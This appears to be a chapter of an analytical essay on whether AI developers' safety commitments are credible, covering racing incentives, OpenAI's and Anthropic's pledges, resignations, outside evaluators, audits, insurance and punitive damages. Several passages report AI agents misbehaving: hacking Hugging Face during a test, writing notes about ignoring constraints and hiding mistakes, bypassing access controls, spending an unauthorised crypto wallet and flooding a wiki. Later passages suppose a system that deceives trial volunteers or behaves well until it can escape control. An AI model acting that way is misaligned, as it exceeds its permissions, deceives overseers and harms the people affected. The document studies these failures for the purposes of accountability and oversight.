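An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would kill the developers and their families too, so some people conclude that developers are already fully exposed to the risk and need no further penalty. Some of the developers' own staff take the danger seriously. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that one of Coxon's colleagues put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%.

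If an AI system caused human extinction, its developers would die too, whereas Oz, the fictional fund manager, could walk away from his investors' losses. But this argument covers only the very worst outcomes, since an AI system that shut down a distant hospital would not hurt its makers. Everybody also shares the risk of extinction, so it can't be used to tell which developers are careful. And as with any ruin, removing the careless developer afterward would be too late to protect anyone.

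The gains are much less equal. Many people would benefit from new medicines or faster economic growth, but the founders would also get enormous fortunes and perhaps a place in history. Suppose releasing a system adds a one-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone. At $13 million a life, an average person would want about $13,000 to accept that risk. Someone who expects $1,000 worth of benefits from the system would refuse, but a founder who expects a billion dollars might accept the same risk.

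Developers may also believe that the risk is smaller than other people think. People who consider it unacceptable are less likely to join an AI company and more likely to leave, as Coxon did, so those who remain tend to be more optimistic. Stockton Rush similarly lost the employees who most doubted his submersible. But optimism cannot be the whole explanation, because Coxon's colleague gave his estimate while still working there.

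Some people at AI companies accept that the risk is high but think a rival would build the system anyway. Suppose a developer believes that their company's system would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, that a rival's would have a 10% chance, and that only the first system built matters. If the company drops out, the risk is 10%. If it races and has an even chance of winning, the risk averages 7.5%, so a developer who fears for their life has a reason to race.

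That conclusion depends on whether racing makes the systems more dangerous. If competition leads both companies to cut their testing, and each risk rises by half, the average risk becomes 11.25%. The developer would then be safer dropping out, even by its own estimates. Weil gives some reason to expect such an effect. He suggests that Meta helped other companies catch up when it released Llama 3.1 for anyone to download, and that this kind of help could push the leading developers to hurry.

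The rival may make the same calculation and believe that its own system is safer, though they cannot both be right. Each company would be safer stopping if it could be sure the other would stop too, so their shared exposure to a catastrophe gives them a reason to seek an agreement or a law that binds them both. Without one, fear of that catastrophe may keep them both racing.

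## Which AI safety commitments held when keeping them was costly?

Even without such an agreement, frontier developers have promised since 2023 to fund safety research, test their models, publish the results and, in some cases, stop work if a model becomes too dangerous. These promises were easy to make. They become informative once keeping one would mean losing money, time or customers.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is committed to safety. Suppose also that a committed developer would keep a costly promise 90% of the time and an uncommitted one 20% of the time. If the developer keeps the promise, the observer should raise the estimate to 82%. But if keeping it also brings good publicity, an uncommitted developer might keep it 70% of the time, and the estimate should rise only to 56%. If keeping the promise has not yet been costly, both kinds of developer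 would have kept it, and the estimate should stay at 50%.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. This was a sacrifice because OpenAI also needed its scarce chips to train new models and serve ChatGPT's customers.

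OpenAI disbanded the team ten months later and said it was spreading the team's work across its research. About six people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI had never fulfilled the pledge. They said the company's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips, even though the team's total computing budget never came close to 20%. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

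OpenAI refused the team's requests and then dissolved it, so it would be hard for the company to argue that a small first-year budget did not break the promise because the four years run until mid-2027. The pledge would also have become easier to keep over time, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's computing power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 2.5% of the total by 2026. The main evidence against OpenAI comes from unnamed insiders, some of whom may have resented the company, but OpenAI could have answered them by publishing how much computing power the team received.

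### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As the research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of capability and it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic could have lost its position among the leading developers if it had paused for long.

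The policy did lead Anthropic to add safeguards. In May 2025 it applied stricter protections, known as ASL-3, to models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The protections included software that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic says it could do this at reasonable cost. Eight days before applying the protections, however, it narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It said that few employees could steal a model, and that the greater danger was users tricking the model into helping them. That may be correct, but a company that could not meet the old standard in time would have made the same change.

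On February 24, 2026, Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause. It now plans to adopt some safeguards whatever its rivals do, and recommends others for the whole industry that it will not commit to following alone. Anthropic (2026) explained that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards by itself. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

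New evidence made the thresholds hard to apply. Anthropic's models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. This is a good reason to rewrite the thresholds but a weaker reason to drop the commitment to pause, because Anthropic had already handled the uncertainty by applying the stricter safeguards anyway.

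Anthropic says it already recognised in 2023 that some later safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible for a single company to implement alone. It hoped governments would be helping by the time it needed those safeguards, but by 2026 that help had not come.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. This may well be true, but a developer that cared only about keeping up would make the same argument, so an observer can't use it to tell whether a developer is committed to safety. Anthropic also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the promise before it had to choose between pausing and keeping up, and nobody can know which it would have done. The promise could not bind Anthropic, whose board could always change it. The company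 had also warned from the start that it might revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In two situations, Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. A company three months ahead would therefore be committed to a delay of no more than about three months.

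The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the model is safe. Anthropic will then match their precautions, delaying if necessary. The promise lapses if even one competitor is careless or secretive. If there are four competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of providing the evidence, the chance that all four will is 41%. In other situations Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, which leaves it free to carry on.

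Anthropic also defines what counts as highly capable. It revised the definition in April 2026 and again in July. In July it considered a case in which AI speeds up research a great deal but overall progress is no faster than before, because other sources of progress have slowed. It decided that this would not cross the threshold, explaining that the threshold is meant to catch runaway acceleration and has been hard to define. The decision is reasonable given that explanation, but it also resolves an ambiguity in a way that makes delays less likely.

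OpenAI made a similar exception earlier. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles catastrophic risks, has allowed it to adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 describes its security measures as recommendations for the industry as a whole, on the grounds that they protect society only if all relevant developers adopt similar ones.

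Such a clause lets a promise lapse just when competition makes it hard to keep. An honest company might still want one, to tell the public in advance how it expects to behave under pressure. OpenAI's conditions are stricter than a plain right to match the least careful competitor, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

### Late and missing safety reports

Some promises are easy to keep. In July 2023 Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and four other companies agreed with the White House to publish reports on significant new models. In May 2024 Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, were among 16 companies that promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Writing up tests that a company has already done takes a few people a few weeks. The main burden is delaying a launch until the report is ready.

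Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its best model, on March 25, 2025, and published a short safety report about three weeks later. Google said that the March release was "experimental" and that it publishes reports when a model becomes generally available, but large numbers of people could already use the model. In August, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitment. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and had tested the model rigorously.

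xAI published a draft framework on time in February 2025, but the draft covered only future models. It promised a revised version within three months and took six. It also released Grok 4 in July without a safety report and published one six weeks later. An adviser to xAI, Dan Hendrycks, said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, so here too the failure may have been in reporting rather than testing. Outsiders couldn't check either company's account at the time.

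OpenAI published no separate safety report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying that it was not a frontier model. Anthropic disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished one round of required tests three days late. In the same announcement, it extended the time allowed between tests from three months to six.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the eight White House commitments, using a detailed rubric that gave credit for what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. They averaged 17% on this, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

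The scores depend on disclosure, and a company has good reasons to keep some of its defences secret, so a zero here does not mean that a company leaves its models unguarded. The scores also don't reflect how much each commitment costs to keep. OpenAI came first even though, according to Fortune's sources, it had broken its most expensive promise. That promise was not on the White House list, and a company can score well on such a list by doing the many cheap things on it.

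### Models that developers held back

Developers have also held models back. Anthropic wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and gained a lead with the public that lasted for years, so Anthropic's decision looks extremely expensive in hindsight. But how strongly the decision signals commitment depends on what Anthropic expected it to cost at the time. Hardly anyone then expected a chatbot to become so popular so quickly, and Anthropic was a small company with no product to sell.

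In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it. Critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. OpenAI released the model nine months later, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. That doesn't establish whether the delay was needless or a sensible precaution against a risk that did not materialise.

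OpenAI's delay of its Astra model in 2026 is a better test because the company had made a promise beforehand. In July, some of its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI responded with a two-week pause in its latest models' reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety. On August 7, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the most dangerous level in the company's framework. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance.

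The framework then required OpenAI to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI kept many tasks involving Astra on hold and did not restart its largest planned training run until August 28. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI confirmed that the model had reached the critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient. It released the model on September 3, the date on its *Safety overview* (2026).

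The delay therefore lasted at most 27 days from the first announcement. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI says the new security measures caused "great cost and delays" to its research. The only figure it gives is an estimate that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. The pause also came at a bad time. Liu (2026), writing in Chinese for the business news outlet Yicai, reports that OpenAI's revenue rose from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, while its operating loss grew from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed that OpenAI was not catching up with Anthropic. If the delay reduced revenue by a tenth for 27 days, it would have cost about $200 million.

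Liu also reports that some people online suspected the pause was marketing, and declaring a model dangerously capable does advertise it. Others wondered whether AI companies would start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly, and asked how anyone outside OpenAI could check its safeguards. Altman said the pause would delay later models more than the next one, which makes it harder to see what OpenAI loses by pausing.

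Another possible motive is regulation. OpenAI told the White House about the delay voluntarily, while the administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries, which would hold back OpenAI's competitors too. A company that sincerely feared its own models would also want this coordination, so his call fits both explanations.

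OpenAI has sometimes been cautious without seeking attention for it. According to Mowshowitz, when it took an internal model offline earlier in 2026 to build new safeguards, it kept the news off its main account for fear that it would look like hype. There is also some evidence that Astra was better behaved. In OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face incident, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI credits this partly to work that began long before the pause, so the delay's own effect can't be determined from these figures.

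In the same month, OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team* (2026). The reorganisation resembles what happened to Superalignment, but it does not prove that anyone neglected the team's work.

Anthropic also held back. In June 2026, about four months after withdrawing its promise to pause, it released a safer version of Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities. One of its managers told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. A developer can evidently hold back without a promise to do so.

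### Anthropic's refusal to the Defense Department

Anthropic's most expensive decision of 2026 was about how customers could use its models, not how safe the models were. It had a contract worth up to $200 million with the US Defense Department, and its terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. On February 26 the chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement, writing that current AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

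President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Defense Department declared the company a risk to its supply chain, which threatened its business with every defence contractor. Anthropic sued in March and told the court that these actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related measure.

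The refusal is hard to explain as a bid for publicity alone, because the threatened punishment was far larger than the contract and Anthropic could not have known that the publicity would make up for it. The refusal did win the company a great deal of admiration, and within days Claude was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Self-interest may also have played a part in other ways, since the contract was small compared with the company's revenue and giving way could have upset the employees it most needed to keep. The government's view was that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy.

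So the refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic was committed to two limits on how governments use AI. A company could hold firmly to those limits and still train dangerous models in a hurry. That same week, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. Anyone who had tried to predict one of these decisions from the other would have been badly wrong.

The refusal did not keep AI out of the department, either. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours, and said the agreement also barred mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. When a customer can switch to a competitor, one company's sacrifice may change who supplies the product more than what the customer does.

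### OpenAI's reports of misbehaviour

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing cases in which its models had acted against their developers' wishes. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first reports under this new disclosure framework. In 27 instances during training, a version of Astra left itself notes about ignoring its normal constraints. In one, it wrote that it should feel no obligation to be subservient. An earlier model told itself in notes to hide its mistakes and "be transparent only if asked". OpenAI could easily have kept these notes private.

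By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). In one, an agent bypassed access controls to download 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website. In another, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Such disclosures embarrass the company and can be used against it, as the states' lawsuits show.

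OpenAI acted partly under outside pressure. It announced the framework a day after outside researchers described how its agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on an old German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. A company gains by revealing its secrets first if it expects outsiders to find them. Most of the 19 cases dated from May or June, but OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

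The framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still leave cases out. Tyler Johnston, who founded a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far would not have covered these events. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was only obeying the law, but it also means nobody can punish an omission.

We can tell little from the number of cases about how OpenAI compares with other developers. Liu notes that Anthropic disclosed three break-ins during its own safety tests in July, and that the British government's AI Security Institute had seen models from both companies take unauthorised actions online. A developer that published nothing might have better-behaved models, or it might not have looked. Reported errors can rise because reporting has improved, as happened with the Danish air traffic controllers, who filed many more reports once they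 had less to fear.

### What a resignation costs

People who leave an AI company over safety often give up money. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could end humanity, told Axios that he had left two months before any of his shares vested, so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. If he had wanted only attention, he could have waited until some of his shares had vested.

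Daniel Kokotajlo risked a loss that is easier to measure when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected refusing to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped such agreements and let him keep the shares. Anthropic now promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy not to impose agreements that would stop current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. That promise is worth having because outsiders learn much less from resignations if companies can pay people to leave quietly.

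David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October 2026. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) says he called the company's culture "broken", and that OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's criticism is important because his job required him to know what the company's tests had found. His departure is harder to judge as a costly signal without knowing what he gave up.

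Public attention is a poor guide to the strength of this evidence. Fortune (2026) compared Coxon's post, which drew more than 100 million views within days, with Leike's very similar post in 2024, which drew 6.1 million. A resignation from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 drew about one million. Leike had led his company's main safety research team, so if views measured the strength of the evidence, his post should have drawn far more. People who resign may also be seeking influence or a job elsewhere, and Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of resigning.

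Coxon's sacrifice shows that he believed his warning, but not that it was correct. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, gave it some support by replying publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Hubinger also took a risk by admitting this about his own employer, but he stayed. He and Coxon seem to have agreed about the danger and disagreed about whether a worried researcher does more good inside the company or outside it, so we cannot conclude that the people who stay think the work is safe.

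### Who decides that a promise is broken?

The five questions about genuine and performed institutions are useful here mainly because they show how much of each promise the developer controls.

| | OpenAI's computing pledge | Anthropic's promise to pause | OpenAI's rule for critical models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | OpenAI's leaders | Anthropic's board, after consulting its trust | OpenAI's leaders |
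| What would count as failure? | Providing less than 20% by mid-2027 | Going ahead without the required safeguards | Developing or releasing Astra without adequate safeguards |
| What does the decider then lose? | Reputation, researchers and possibly a lawsuit | Reputation and researchers | Reputation, customers and political goodwill |
| Can the decider escape first? | Yes, by dissolving the team | Yes, by revising the policy | Yes, by judging the safeguards adequate |
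| Does failure lead to removal or correction? | Not before the states sued in 2026 | The promise ended before anyone could test it | OpenAI fixed weaknesses after the Hugging Face hack |

OpenAI's rule did best, because the company made the promise in advance and gave something up by slowing down when it found that a model might have reached the critical level. But OpenAI also wrote the rule, ran the tests and decided when it had done enough. A developer that only wanted to appear careful could have done much the same and released the model after a similar delay. To judge whether OpenAI was careful or only wanted to appear so, an outsider would need to see how Astra performed before and after the new safeguards, and whether anyone at OpenAI had argued for waiting longer.

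California law allows the state to fine a developer for failing to follow its published safety framework, but Anthropic handles its duties under that law in a document separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Breaching the policy would therefore not necessarily breach the framework that California can enforce.

Counting broken promises would also be unfair to developers that promise more. Anthropic was criticized for withdrawing a commitment to pause, but a company that had never made one could not face that criticism. It is fairer to compare what developers did in similar circumstances. By that standard, Google and xAI deserve criticism for their late reports, because publishing on time would have required so little sacrifice. Anthropic's withdrawn promise is harder to judge, because keeping it might have meant losing its place at the frontier, and no other leading developer has yet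 faced that choice.

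## Could auditors, insurers and courts make AI developers bear more of the risk?

OpenAI wrote its own rule for Astra, ran the tests and decided when its safeguards were good enough. This is unusual, according to an essay in Fortune (2026), since Boeing does not decide alone whether a new plane is ready to fly. Lawyers and economists have proposed giving outsiders more power over frontier developers, or making the developers pay for more of the harm they could cause. Outside checks only help if the people doing them are willing to give an unwelcome answer, which depends partly on what they lose by approving an unsafe system.

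### What evaluators have at stake

In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was little risk of a catastrophe from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

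If METR approves a dangerous model, it will lose some of its reputation and perhaps some donors, but it is unlikely to owe the victims anything. A developer it annoys can cut off its access much sooner. Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing and METR did not change its conclusions.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Some METR staff also have close friends at AI companies and share a research centre with them. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Other critics suspect evaluators of being biased against AI companies. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried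 about AI catastrophes.

METR's record is better than its incentives would suggest. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its finding that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its own conclusion, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

Anthropic then said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It added that evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate. Akinai (2026), writing in Japanese for the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto its risk analysis.

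Anthropic can still withhold evidence from the public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take METR's judgement on trust. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead.

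METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Neither of METR's autumn reviews of the risk report concluded that a model was too dangerous to use, so nobody knows how Anthropic would respond if one did.

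Dario Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. But IndyMac's supervisor missed the danger even though it had many examiners and legal powers over the bank. METR has no such powers over Anthropic.

### Directors, trustees and officials

A company's board has the power to stop it. In November 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, and most of its directors owned no shares in the company. On November 17 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many had expected to sell shares at a price valuing the company at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him lost their seats.

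A law firm's review later found that the directors had acted over a loss of trust in Altman and not over product safety, so the episode was not a clear test of whether a board can stop an unsafe system. But it did show the risk directors take by acting, because those who dismissed him lost their positions within days and would probably have kept them if they had done nothing. The employees had more money at stake than the directors, which gave them a reason to want the company to carry on as before.

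The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of Anthropic's board, is also run by people with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees would serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. A trustee's position therefore depends on the other trustees, which is the kind of peer assessment Taleb distrusts. The trustees also act only indirectly. If Anthropic released an unsafe model, they could replace directors, but the release would already have happened.

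Government institutes that test models have even less say. Britain's AI Security Institute has said it is not a regulator and does not aim to certify any system as safe. Its officials would face criticism if they missed a serious danger, but they may have more reason to worry about a change in political priorities, like the one in 2025, when the American government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

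### When the client pays the checker

In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits too. If developers choose and pay their own auditors, as companies usually do for financial audits, the auditors will have a reason to please them.

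Credit-rating agencies had this problem before 2008. Investors originally paid for ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging bond issuers instead. An issuer that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. In 2006 Moody's gave its highest rating to an average of 30 mortgage-related securities every working day. It later downgraded 83% of that year's top-rated mortgage securities, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

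Those figures do not prove that the fees caused the mistakes, since the fall in house prices would have made a disinterested agency's ratings look wrong too. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found better evidence in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Moody's began charging issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's in 1974. In between, Standard & Poor's gave the same bonds lower ratings than Moody's did, on average. The difference disappeared after Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too.

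The rating agencies paid relatively little for their errors. Standard & Poor's settled with the American authorities for about $1.4 billion in 2015 and Moody's for about $860 million in 2017, and they are still the two largest.

An auditing firm can have its survival at stake without the people who sign its audits being careful. Arthur Andersen audited Enron, which paid the firm $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for consulting. After Enron's fraud came to light, a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice because its staff had destroyed documents. The firm collapsed in 2002, three years before the Supreme Court overturned the verdict. Most of its 28,000 American employees had nothing to do with Enron. The partners who handled Enron's account would have lost a valuable client by being strict, while the whole firm shared the risk of their being lenient.

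Changing who pays auditors can make their reports more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) reports an experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants responded by polluting less.

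AI developers could pay into a similar fund, but the auditors' work would be harder to check. An engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney a second time, but Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. A model may do well on a test because its training taught it how to pass. Without an agreed method, it is difficult to show that an auditor was careless, and auditors may resort to checking whether the developer has filled in the right documents.

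How auditors are paid also affects how hard they look for problems. Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, used game theory to compare ways for a government to reward private auditors. They warn against paying auditors only when they catch unsafe behaviour, because companies would adjust to the level of scrutiny and auditors would then have little reason to develop better tests. They recommend paying auditors by default and withholding the money from those who miss something they should have found.

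### Licensed verifiers or compulsory insurance

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government sets safety goals and licenses private verifiers to check whether developers meet them. Developers must pay for the checks, and verifiers compete to provide them. Supporters think verifiers will understand the technology better than a government agency would and update their standards faster. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire such verifiers.

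Some verification schemes offer developers legal protection in return for being certified. Ball (2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which a certified developer would not be liable when customers misuse its models. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have offered certified developers protection from liability, and a pilot scheme in Connecticut will give them a weaker advantage in court. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes these schemes, says verification should be compulsory where the possible harm is catastrophic. Legal protection reduces what a developer can lose, so it makes sense only if the verifier is a better safeguard than the threat of a lawsuit. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

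The main objection is that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers, as bond issuers chose and paid the rating agencies. Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* suggests compulsory liability insurance instead, because an insurer risks its own capital.

In an invented example, a developer pays a verifier $20 million a year and will leave if its system fails the test. Approving the system carries a 1% chance a year of a disaster that would destroy the verifier's $500 million business. Approval therefore protects $20 million in fees at an expected cost of $5 million. An insurer that must pay $5 billion after the same disaster has an expected cost of $50 million, so it would turn down a $20 million premium and ask the developer to pay more or make the system safer.

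Developers would pay the premiums and probably pass some of the cost on to customers. Insurers can reduce losses after selling a policy. The Institute for Law & AI points to car insurers, which offer safety training and use devices that monitor how people drive.

Allen doubts that insurers can do this for AI yet, because they cannot see which models their customers use, how they use them, or whether the safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had learned to price the risk but not to make their customers reduce it. An insurer that underestimates the chance of disaster, putting it at 0.1%, will gladly accept the $20 million.

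AIG, a giant American insurer, made a mistake of this kind before 2008. It promised to cover losses on more than $70 billion of securities, many of them backed by mortgages, and the government had to commit about $182 billion to rescue it. AIG had a great deal of its own money at stake and still misjudged such securities, as did the rating agencies, which had little at stake.

Weil and Arnold (2025) add that insurance probably won't work unless the law also makes developers liable. If a court would not make a developer pay for a certain kind of harm, the insurer has nothing to pay out and no reason to demand precautions against it.

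Compulsory insurance is also limited by how much insurers can pay. It solves the judgment-proof problem only if the insurer can pay for harm that the injurer cannot, and a frontier developer may be richer than its insurer. American nuclear plants must each carry about $500 million of liability insurance, which Anthropic earns in less than three days. A policy of that size would do little to compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Its main value would be that an outsider had examined the risk and would lose money by misjudging it.

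### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make developers strictly liable, which means they would pay for the harm their systems cause even if they had taken reasonable care. American courts already apply this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers. But no court can collect damages for a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer, so Weil would make the developer pay earlier, when a smaller accident reveals the danger.

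In Weil's example, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial. The system struggles to find volunteers and manipulates people into taking part, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The victims can sue for their injuries, but the accident also shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goals. Weil would have the court add punitive damages for the uninsurable risk the developer took by training or releasing such a system.

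The damages have to be larger if near misses are rare. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $13 trillion, roughly the value of a million lives, and has a one-in-10,000 chance of happening each year. A precaution that costs $500 million a year would halve the risk of both near misses and catastrophes. It would be worth buying because it would prevent an average of $650 million of catastrophic harm a year. But the developer can pay no more than $100 billion after any one accident.

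In Weil's first case, there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, so the developer can expect one every ten years, and damages of $13 billion for each would cover the full cost of the catastrophic risk. In his second case, there are only 10 near misses for every catastrophe, so the developer can expect one every 1,000 years, and the damages for each would have to be $1.3 trillion, of which the developer can pay only $100 billion. The table excludes ordinary compensation for the near misses.

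| | Developer's average annual saving from the precaution | Does it buy the precaution? |
|---|---|---|
| Liability for the catastrophe only | $5 million | No |
| Punitive damages, 1,000 near misses per catastrophe | $655 million | Yes |
| Punitive damages, 10 near misses per catastrophe | $55 million | No |

Weil accepts this limit and says that if near misses are rare, the government may have to approve systems before release, as it does with drugs. He also notes that a system which understood its situation might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control, so the most dangerous systems could give the fewest warnings.

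American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that punitive damages will rarely be lawful if they reach ten times the victim's compensation. If the volunteers in the clinical trial lost $10 million, Weil's damages of $13 billion would be 1,300 times that loss.

Heavy penalties for near misses would also discourage developers from searching their own records for incidents like the Medicare breach. Reducing the penalties for companies that report promptly would help, as long as the penalty for concealment remained much larger.

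### Making rivals share the bill

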